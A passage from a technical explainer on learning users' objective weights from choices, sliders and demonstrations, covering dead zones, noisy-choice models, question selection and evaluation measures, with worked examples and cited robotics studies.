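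Freedman and colleagues prove that such mistakes can cancel out. If the user would pick the same option from either menu, and the real and assumed menus are as likely to be swapped as not, the average harm is zero. But in the worst cases, the robot infers that the user chose the available option with the lowest true reward, so it learns the opposite of what they want. One simulated person in their experiments considers only routes that end at a goal, and picks a long one that crosses lava. The robot assumes that the person also considered a route that avoids the lava and stops short of the goal, so it infers very inaccurate preferences.

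### Where the user stopped turning

Many systems would record the dial's position along with the behavior the user accepted. That position is not necessarily the user's weight, because every position within a dead zone produces the same behavior. This is a deduction from the dead zones rather than a finding from real logs.

A user who cares only about the answers has no reason to prefer one position in a dead zone to another, so where they stop depends on how they searched. Suppose a user with a weight of 0.45, who likes B best, has a dial with steps of 0.1. They stop at 0.4 if they turn up from 0, and at 0.5 if they turn down from 1. On a continuous dial, they would stop just above 1/3 or just below 4/7, about 0.24 apart.

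The effect is larger for C. A user who wants C and starts from 1 never moves the dial, while one who starts from 0 stops just past 4/7. If the dial starts at 0.5, everyone who wants C stops near 4/7 and everyone who wants A stops near 1/3. The recorded positions would then cluster at the switching weights even if the users' true weights were evenly spread. Developers could check for this by starting the dial at a random position for each user and seeing whether the clusters move.

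The direction of search can even change which behavior the user accepts. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.6 and accepts any behavior whose weighted sum is within 0.5 of the best. Sweeping upward, they reject A but accept B, which scores 5.6 when the best possible score is 6. Sweeping downward, they accept C immediately. The log would show B at 0.4 for the upward sweep and C at 1 for the downward sweep.

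A log of the whole search is more useful than the final position because it shows which behaviors the user compared. Someone who went up from A and stopped at B has never seen C, so if they took the best answer so far, their weight is at least 1/3 but could be anything above that. Someone who came down from C and stopped at B has a weight of at most 4/7. Only a user who tried all three and returned to B has given evidence for both limits.

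A weight's position within a dead zone can be informative if the user chose the number deliberately, for instance because they wanted thoroughness to count four times as much as brevity. It can also be informative if a KL penalty or an average over prompts makes the behavior change within what would otherwise be a dead zone.

### Predicting the choice in a new task

Suppose a user accepted C as their best option, and the assistant now has to write reports for them. A report can be short, medium or long, with (thoroughness, brevity) scores of (5, 9), (8, 2) and (8.2, 0.2) respectively. The switching weights on thoroughness are 0.7 and 0.9.

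The user's weight is between 4/7 and 1, and the new switches divide this range into three parts. If every weight in the range is equally likely, the chance that the user wants a short report is

(0.7 − 4/7) / (1 − 4/7) = 0.3

The chances of medium and long reports are 47% and 23%. Using the exact weight on the dial would hide this uncertainty. A user who stopped at 0.6 would get short reports and one who stopped at 1 would get long ones, even though both accepted the same answers.

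*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) distinguishes three ways to act on a set of possible rewards. "Best-case" methods pick one reward from the set arbitrarily. "Worst-case" methods minimize the largest possible loss. "On-average" methods minimize the expected loss, given a prior probability for each reward. The table shows how much weighted score the user would lose with each style of report.

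| Report | Chance of being best | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 1.07 | 3.20 |
| Medium | 47% | 0.22 | 1.29 |
| Long | 23% | 0.44 | 1.94 |

Medium is the best choice by both the average and the worst case, even though the user would more likely than not prefer another behavior. In any weighted sum, each behavior's score is linear in the weight, so its average over the range equals its score at the average weight, which here is 11/14, or about 0.79. A best-case method could pick any of the three behaviors.

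The percentages depend on what "equally likely" means. A user's weight can also be written as the number of points of thoroughness they need to make up for losing one point of brevity, which is (1 − w)/w. After a choice of C, this number is between 0 and 3/4. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chances become 43%, 42% and 15%, and a short report narrowly becomes the most likely favorite. Both priors are flat and use the same observation, so the prediction depends partly on how the observer chose to write the weight.

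Some predictions don't depend on the prior. If C becomes unavailable, the user will choose D from the remaining original policies, because D beats A, B and E at every weight above 4/7. If D is also unavailable, the user will choose E unless their weight is below 0.6.

These predictions work because the developer can score every option and only the weight is unknown. Transfer is much riskier with unrestricted rewards. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that correctly learns which of three places a user likes best but reverses the other two. The mistake has no effect until the favorite becomes unreachable, and then the agent goes to the worst place. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to. If the probabilities of reaching each state change, many kinds of training data place essentially no limits on the learned reward in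 the situations that changed.

### Questions that narrow the range

A question narrows the range of a user's possible weights only if it compares different behaviors that tie at a weight inside that range. Suppose the weight is known to be between 4/7 and 1. Asking the user to compare the dial at 0.7 and 0.9 adds no information, since both settings give C. Asking them to choose between B and C doesn't help either, because a user with any weight in the range would give the same answer.

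The options don't have to be anyone's favorite. For a user who accepted B, whose weight is between 1/3 and 4/7, these comparisons between other policies would all help:

- A or E, which tie at 5/11
- A or D, which tie at 6/13
- A or C, which tie at 1/2
- C or E, which tie at 5/9

For a user who accepted C, B and E are the only pair of the five policies that ties inside the range. They tie at 0.6, so asking the user about them could at best raise the lower limit from 0.571 to 0.6. To learn more, the observer needs a different task.

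If the user picks the medium style for the reports, the weight is between 0.7 and 0.9. Another task with a switch at 0.8 would halve that range again. If an observer can always find a task whose switch is in the middle of the remaining range, three such tasks reduce the range left by C from 0.43 to about 0.05. Tasks that arrive by chance narrow the range more slowly. If their switches are spread randomly and evenly over the whole dial, it takes about 19 tasks to reduce the range to an average of 0.1.

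Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyze the same kind of problem for yes-or-no decisions. In their running example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. An optimal doctor treats when the probability of a heart attack is at least some threshold c, which reflects how bad it is to treat a healthy patient compared with missing a sick one. To find c to within ε, an observer needs a number of decisions proportional to

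1 / (p · ε)

where p measures how densely the cases are packed near the threshold. If every case is obvious, then p is zero and no number of decisions reveals c, because doctors with very different thresholds would all do the same thing.

A user's weight corresponds to the threshold, and a task's switching weight corresponds to the probability. In the earlier example, the switching weights of the 1,000 prompts were evenly spaced between 0.3 and 0.7. If a user with a weight of 0.5 chose between the short and the long answer to every prompt, the choices would determine the weight to within 0.0004. A user with a weight of 0.8 would choose the long answer every time, so the choices would show only that the weight is at least 0.7.

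*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a system that acts for the same person in a sequence of tasks and tries to surprise them as few times as possible. In the report example, either reaction to a medium report narrows down the user's weight. If the user is happy with it, the weight is between 0.7 and 0.9. If the user asks for a short one instead, the weight is below 0.7.

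All this assumes that the user applies the same weight to every task, and that a point of thoroughness means the same thing in each. If either assumption fails, the ranges from different tasks may not overlap. For example, if a user accepts C and then makes a choice that requires a weight below 0.5, no weight fits both choices. The contradiction is useful evidence that something in the model is wrong, but it does not identify the cause, which could be a changed preference, a non-linear preference, an error in the menu or a slip by the user.

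### Noisy choices

A model of noisy choice replaces the sharp limits with probabilities. The simplest assumes that the user gives the answer their weights imply with some fixed probability, the *accuracy*. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) uses this idea to learn which route a user wants a robot to take. Its equivalence regions are weight cells, and the method tracks the probability that the user's weights are in each one.

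Suppose that all weights are equally likely at first, so the cells of A, B and C start with probabilities of 33%, 24% and 43%. The user then picks B over C, and B over A. With an accuracy of 0.9, each answer multiplies a cell's probability by 0.9 if it fits the cell and by 0.1 if it contradicts it. After rescaling, B's cell has a probability of 74%. The same two answers give it 56% with an accuracy of 0.8, and 100% with an accuracy of 1, which restores the hard limits.

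Another common version assumes that users make more mistakes when the options are close. In this *Boltzmann* model, the chance of choosing policy i is

P(i) = exp(Sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/T)

where S is the weighted sum, the sum in the denominator runs over everything on the menu, and T is the amount of noise. This is the formula for a KL penalty with equal reference probabilities, but here it describes the user instead of the assistant. The table shows what an observer should believe after one choice of B from a menu of A, B and C, if all weights were equally likely beforehand.

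| Assumed noise T | Chance that w is in B's cell | Middle 90% of the belief about w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.19 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.09 to 0.68 |

The width of the final range therefore depends partly on the user and partly on the T that the observer assumed. It also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by 10 without changing T has the same effect as dividing T by 10. Wilde and colleagues prefer their own version partly because its accuracy does not depend on this scale.

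Strangely, a noisy user can reveal more than a perfect one. A perfect user with a weight of 0.5 picks B over C every time, which shows only that the weight is below 4/7. A Boltzmann user with the same weight and T = 1 picks C 27% of the time. Given enough choices, the observer can solve for the weight:

w = 4/7 + (T/14) ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ 0.5

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for comparisons between sequences of actions. We can infer how much better one option is from how often someone mistakenly chooses the other, but choices made without mistakes show only which is better. They warn that inferring the size of the difference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

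In this example, the inferred weight depends heavily on the assumed model of the user's choices. An observer who assumed T = 2 would calculate a weight of 0.43 from the same choices. The observer could correct that error by also using the choices between A and B, which depend on w and T in a different way, so the two frequencies together determine both numbers. An observer who assumed a fixed accuracy would instead conclude that the user is 73% accurate and has a weight somewhere below 4/7, a range that covers more than half of the dial. The choices between B and C fit this model just as well as the model with T, which gives an exact weight.

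Another problem with the Boltzmann model is that similar options on the menu strongly influence it, according to earlier work cited by Botros and colleagues. Suppose the menu contains three almost identical versions of C. A perfect user's choices would not change, but the model gives each version its own probability, which makes C more likely overall. At T = 1, the weight at which B is as likely as all versions of C together falls from 0.57 to 0.49, so a choice of B becomes evidence for a lower weight than before.

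Noise also makes a wrong model easier to overlook. With sharp limits, a choice of E from all five policies fits no weight, so the observer knows something is wrong. Under the Boltzmann model with T = 0.1, the same choice looks like a mistake by someone whose weight is near 4/7. The observer needs repeated choices to catch the error. E is never the best policy, so the model never makes it the most likely choice, however large T is. If a user picks E more often than any other policy, noise around a weighted sum can't explain it.

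## Experiments that learn weights from choices and demonstrations

Suppose a system estimates a user's weight on thoroughness as 0.6 when it is really 0.8. The estimate is wrong, but both weights select C, so the user still gets the answers they want. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the researchers evaluate the estimated weight or the resulting answers.

One common measure is *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 1 when their proportions match. Another is *relative reward*, the weighted score the user gets from the behavior chosen for them, divided by the best score they could get. In this example, alignment is 0.94 and relative reward is 1.

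For a user with a true weight of 0.5, estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 both have an alignment of 0.98. The estimate of 0.4 selects B, this user's best policy, but 0.6 selects C, which gives a relative reward of 0.83. Alignment is the same for both errors because it does not depend on the switching weight at 4/7.

When the true weight is close to a switching weight, a jump barely changes relative reward or regret. For example, if the true weight is 0.56 and the estimate is 0.58, the user gets C instead of B, but relative reward is still 0.97.

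Both measures require the true weights, which researchers know only for simulated users. With real people, researchers can test how well the learned weights predict a person's answers to further questions, or ask whether the person likes the result.

### A slider for strength of preference

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used all of these measures. In the method, a person compares two robot paths and moves a slider toward the one they prefer, farther for a stronger preference. In the alternative, *soft choice*, the person can choose only the first path, the second path or "about equal".

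Their model of a user without noise puts the slider at

ψ = (S₁ − S₂) / (αδ)

where S₁ and S₂ are the weighted scores of the two options and δ is the largest difference between any two available options. The slider stops at −1 and 1, and α is the fraction of δ at which the user pushes it all the way to the end.

A slider answer can show where a weight lies inside a dead zone, which a choice between the same two options can't do. Everyone with a weight above 4/7 picks C over B, but if α is 1, the slider's position is (14w − 8)/(20w − 10), which rises from 0 at w = 4/7 to 0.53 at 0.8 and 0.6 at 1. However, people may use the slider differently. Someone with a weight of 0.65 and an α of 0.7 would stop at 0.52, almost the same place as someone with a weight of 0.8 and an α of 1, so the system has to estimate α along with the weights.

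The main simulation was a driving task with ten objectives, such as keeping to a lane and avoiding another car. Each method had 284 runs, from 71 sets of true weights and four values of α. The researchers chose questions by information gain, by maximum regret, or at random. *Information gain* picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. *Maximum regret* picks two paths that would each be a serious mistake if the other were the user's best. The table shows averages after 20 questions.

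| Question selection | Alignment, soft choice | Alignment, slider | Relative reward, soft choice | Relative reward, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the values in its main text differ by up to 0.04. The slider improved every average, but the methods rank differently on the two measures. With slider answers, maximum regret had lower alignment but slightly higher relative reward than random questions. After five slider questions, maximum regret was lower than information gain on alignment (0.57 against 0.62) but higher on relative reward (0.96 against 0.92).

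Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies in which people watched a robot arm serve a drink. The system chose among 120 paths, which differed in the drink, the speed, the height and whether the arm passed over a pan. Each person answered ten questions per method, watched the best path for the learned weights, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fit their preferences. They also answered ten more slider questions to test how well the learned weights predicted their answers. This was scored by log-likelihood, which is higher (less negative) when the weights made the person's answers more probable.

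| Participants | Method | Prediction score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 18 | Slider, random questions | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 | Soft choice, random questions | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 | Slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 | Soft choice, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The slider led to much better predictions, but ratings did not differ statistically significantly between the slider and soft choice, and people found soft choice easier to use. Wilde and colleagues suspect that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good path in this task. Dead zones would have this effect because many different weights share the same 120 paths, so better weights often don't change the path the person sees.

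Even the best predictions were weak. The slider had 21 positions, so if the scores use natural logarithms, giving every position equal probability would score 10 × ln(1/21), or about −30.4. The researchers also assumed that people's slider positions vary with a standard deviation of 0.35, which they fitted to a pilot study with three people. They note that such a high value suggests their model of users may be inaccurate. In the five-policy example, C's weight cell is 0.6 wide. A standard deviation of 0.35 is more than half that width, so a single slider answer would give little information about where in the cell a real user's weight lies.

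### How well the measures agree

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) compares alignment with relative reward. In its first example, a vehicle trades path length against jerk for a user who weights them equally. One estimate puts a weight of 0.4 on length and the other 0.6, so both have an alignment of 0.98. Their relative rewards were 0.98 and 0.92 for one destination but 0.95 and 1 for another, so the better estimate for the first trip was the worse one for the second.

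In a larger test that involved no learning, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random sets of weights, picked some of them as true weights, and treated all 100 as possible estimates. They did this 40 times for each of three tasks, which gave 1,000 combinations of a user and a situation per task. The table shows the average correlations.

| Task | Objectives | Alignment and relative reward | Relative reward in one situation and in another |
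|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle paths | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The averages combine very different results. For driving, the correlation between alignment and relative reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96, depending on the user and the situation. In some cases, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the reward, normalized for each case.

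Wilde and Alonso-Mora attribute the disagreement to dead zones and jumps, and note that these can also occur in continuous space. For example, many weights may select the same path, the tightest one around one side of an obstacle, until the weight on a short path is high enough to send the robot around the other side.

They also prove that an alignment just below 1 puts no limit on regret. This is possible because the regret at a switching weight is (Δx + Δy)·|w − w*|, so even a tiny error in the weight causes large regret if the jump is large enough. But the result depends on the scores being unbounded. If both scores lie between 0 and 10, as in the five-policy example, an error of 0.01 in the weight can cause a regret of at most 0.2 points. So when developers know the range of the scores, accurate weights still give them a useful limit on regret.

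A second theorem shows that a high relative reward in one task guarantees nothing about the relative reward in another. For example, if a user's true weight is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.6, both weights select C, so the relative reward is 1. But in the report-writing task from the previous section, the same estimate selects a short report when the user wants a long one, and the relative reward falls to 0.67.

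Scoring the behavior also mixes two kinds of error, since a poor result may come from the learned reward or from the algorithm that searched for a policy, as Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. Gleave and colleagues avoid the search by measuring a distance between the learned and true rewards, called EPIC, and show that a low distance predicts low regret. However, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) argues that EPIC alone gives little insight into real-world accuracy, because people use reward learning when nobody can write down the true reward.

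Reusing the policy from the learning run can also hide errors. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that learned rewards can fail when used to train a new policy, and calls for more tests that include retraining. Such failures are less likely with weights on a few known scores than with a free-form reward, but a new policy could still reach a switching weight that the old one never approached.

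### Choosing the next question

A system that asks only a few questions should not use them on distinctions that don't affect behavior. The 2019 method from Wilde and colleagues chooses questions to rule out as many weight cells as possible, whatever their size. The competing method chooses questions to rule out as much of the weight space as possible, so it may use questions to trim one large cell whose weights all produce the same behavior.

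They tested both methods on a robot that drives through an industrial site. Recruited users had marked areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits on the site's real layout, which produced between 26 and 52 constraints, each with its own unknown weight. Simulated users then answered up to 30 questions. The cell-based method identified the right cell in 70% of 180 trials, compared with 40% for the other method. When the simulated users gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, these rates fell to 42% and 20%, respectively. Misjudging the users' accuracy by 0.1 made little difference.

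The comparison somewhat favors the cell-based method, because success is measured by the probability assigned to the right cell, which the method is designed to raise. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so the method can't list them all and works from a sample.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, note another weakness: in some problems, no question rules out more than a few cells, so learning is slow. They instead propose the maximum-regret rule, which also considers how much the behaviors differ in value. It compares only behaviors that are best for some weights and gives priority to weights that fit the user's earlier answers.

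On the five policies, the rule first compares A with C, because each is worth nothing to a user at the opposite end of the weight range. If a perfectly consistent user picks C, their weight is above 1/2, and only B and C can still be the best. The rule then compares B with C, and if the user picks C again, it selects C and needs no more questions. A method that only narrows the range of possible weights would go on to compare B with E, the only pair that ties at a weight above 4/7, although no answer could change the selected policy.

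Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with *entropy*, their name for a rule based on information gain, over ten questions in three simulated tasks:

- In a driving task with four objectives, entropy learned more accurate weights, but the resulting paths were equally good.
- With more objectives in the same task, at least three quarters of the maximum-regret runs were very close to the best path by the eighth question. Entropy made little progress after the sixth, and its median path error was about 5% at the end.
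- In a mobile robot task with 19 weights, both methods learned the weights equally badly. Maximum regret nevertheless found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while entropy still had an average path error of about 15% after eight.

Maximum regret also produced easier questions than entropy in the driving tasks, because its options differed more in score, which made them easier to tell apart. In the simpler task, a simulated user answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94 under maximum regret and 0.84 under entropy.

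The driving task also provides direct evidence of dead zones. When Wilde and colleagues tried 3,000 random sets of weights, the weight errors were evenly spread, but the path errors clustered at a few values, even though the car could move continuously. Some of this clustering may come from their planner, which replaced a computed path whenever a stored set contained a better one.

In Wilde and colleagues' 2021 simulations with soft choice, information gain did slightly better than maximum regret on relative reward after 20 questions (0.98 against 0.96), without the advantage for maximum regret seen earlier. The task was again driving with many objectives, but the objectives and the model of users' mistakes were different. Both rules also chose from the same 200 optimized paths, whereas entropy had chosen from random paths in the earlier driving tasks. The change in paths is a less likely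 explanation, since giving entropy optimized paths had not changed the earlier results.

Skipping questions that can't change the current behavior loses information that may matter in another task. In the 2021 simulations, when noise was low, weights learned from maximum regret questions predicted answers to new questions less well than weights learned from random questions. Wilde and colleagues explain that maximum regret questions reveal little about the options that are clearly not the best. Comparing B with E doesn't help someone who will only ever use the five policies, but it slightly narrows the range of weights, which might decide between two behaviors elsewhere.

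### Demonstrations and approved plans

A demonstration is a choice from everything the demonstrator could have done, so it can rule out many alternatives at once. But demonstrations can be hard to provide. Wilde and colleagues cite earlier work in which demonstrations required a lot of expertise or too many were needed to be practical.

The two versions of Deep Sea Treasure show how much a demonstration depends on the task. In the version whose front bulges outward, someone who steers to the treasure worth 8.2 reveals a weight on treasure between 0.21 and 0.38. A system that guesses the middle of this range will probably get the weight wrong, but it will choose the right treasure. The same guess will also lead to the right treasure in the original version, where every weight above 0.128 selects the deepest one.

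Learning weights in the original version and transferring them to the other works much less well. A demonstrator who goes to the deepest treasure in the original version reveals only that their weight is at least 0.128, so all nine treasures that have a dead zone in the other version remain possible. A test that scored behavior only in the original version would rate both demonstrations as equally informative.

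If a demonstrator takes the nearest treasure in the outward-bulging version, their weight is between 0 and 0.21. The middle of that range, 0.105, also selects the nearest treasure in the original version. If the true weight is 0.2, this choice loses about 10 points compared with going to the deepest treasure, even though the estimate is off by less than 0.1 and gives perfect behavior in the outward-bulging version.

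An approved radiotherapy plan is also a demonstration, and inverse optimization can search for the weights that make it as close to optimal as possible. A plan on a smooth front determines the weights much more exactly than a plan at a corner does, but accurate recovery may still be difficult. On the nearly flat front from earlier, points with a thoroughness of 2 and 8 correspond to weights of 0.47 and 0.53. The alignment between the two sets of weights is above 0.99, even though the points are near opposite ends of the front. On such a front, a seemingly negligible error in the weights could produce a very different plan.

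Researchers could score weights learned from approved plans in two ways. They could optimize again for the same patient and compare the doses with the approved plan, which tests whether the weights reproduce the demonstration. Or they could use the weights to plan for a new patient and have a physician judge the plan without being told how it was made. Only the second method tests transfer, because a different anatomy gives a different front.

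Neither case has true weights to compare against, and the approved plan is an imperfect record of what the physician wanted. The planner may have run out of time, and the physicians in the study by Müller and colleagues seldom preferred their own plans in a later blind comparison. A method that reproduces approved plans exactly would therefore reproduce the effects of the planner's search as well as the physician's preferences.

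### Simulated users and real people

The experiments differ in who supplied the answers and in what the researchers scored.

| Study | Users | Scored on weights | Scored on behavior in the same task | Scored on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilde and colleagues, 2019 | Simulated | No | Yes, by weight cell | No |
| Wilde and colleagues, 2020 | Simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes, for random estimates |
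| Wilde and colleagues, 2021, simulations | Simulated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wilde and colleagues, 2021, user studies | 18 and 14 people | No | Yes, by rating | No, only new questions |
| Wilde and Alonso-Mora | Simulated, without learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers gave each simulated user a true linear weight, so these experiments can test whether a method recovers that weight and how well it copes with mistakes. However, the mistakes are random noise around a weighted sum. None of the simulated users judges by the lower score, for example, or insists on a minimum for one objective. The users in the study by Botros and colleagues also had linear weights, so the same limit applies to its finding that learning stalls when the stored behaviors come from evenly spaced weights.

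The studies with people test whether the result is acceptable, which is closer to what a developer wants to know, but they can't show that people have linear weights. A participant who wanted orange juice and cared about little else could have given the final path a high rating, and many sets of weights would have produced that path. The researchers asked participants to write down their preferences on each factor beforehand to encourage consistent answers. This makes the data cleaner, but people may be less consistent in ordinary use.

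One response is to drop the linear assumption. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can fit curved relationships between the scores and the reward. Its simulations and user study suggest that the method can learn efficiently from comparisons. Another response is to compare preferences directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a person's preferences over distributions of behavior match those implied by a reward function, so it doesn't require true weights.

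The simulations show that a system can behave well without learning accurate weights, but their results differ on whether good behavior in one situation predicts good behavior in another. In the 2020 driving task, Wilde and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a path's error in the original situation and its error after the other car's starting position changed. The correlation for weight error was only 0.28. In the later driving test from Wilde and Alonso-Mora, the correlation between relative rewards in two situations averaged 0.48.

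Two design differences could explain much of this gap, although neither paper tests them. The earlier study drew true weights that could be negative, including some that reward a car for leaving the road, while the later one used only positive weights. Very bad estimates tend to be bad everywhere, so including them raises a correlation. The earlier study also appears to have pooled 200 estimates for each of 40 users into one correlation, while the later one computed a separate correlation for each user and situation and averaged them. Differences between users can raise the pooled correlation without helping to predict which estimate is best for a particular user.

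The kind of objective also matters. In the 2020 mobile robot task, behavior on one route did not predict behavior on another at all. Each weight applied to a particular area of the map, and a route that never comes near an area gives the user no reason to reveal how much they want the robot to avoid it.
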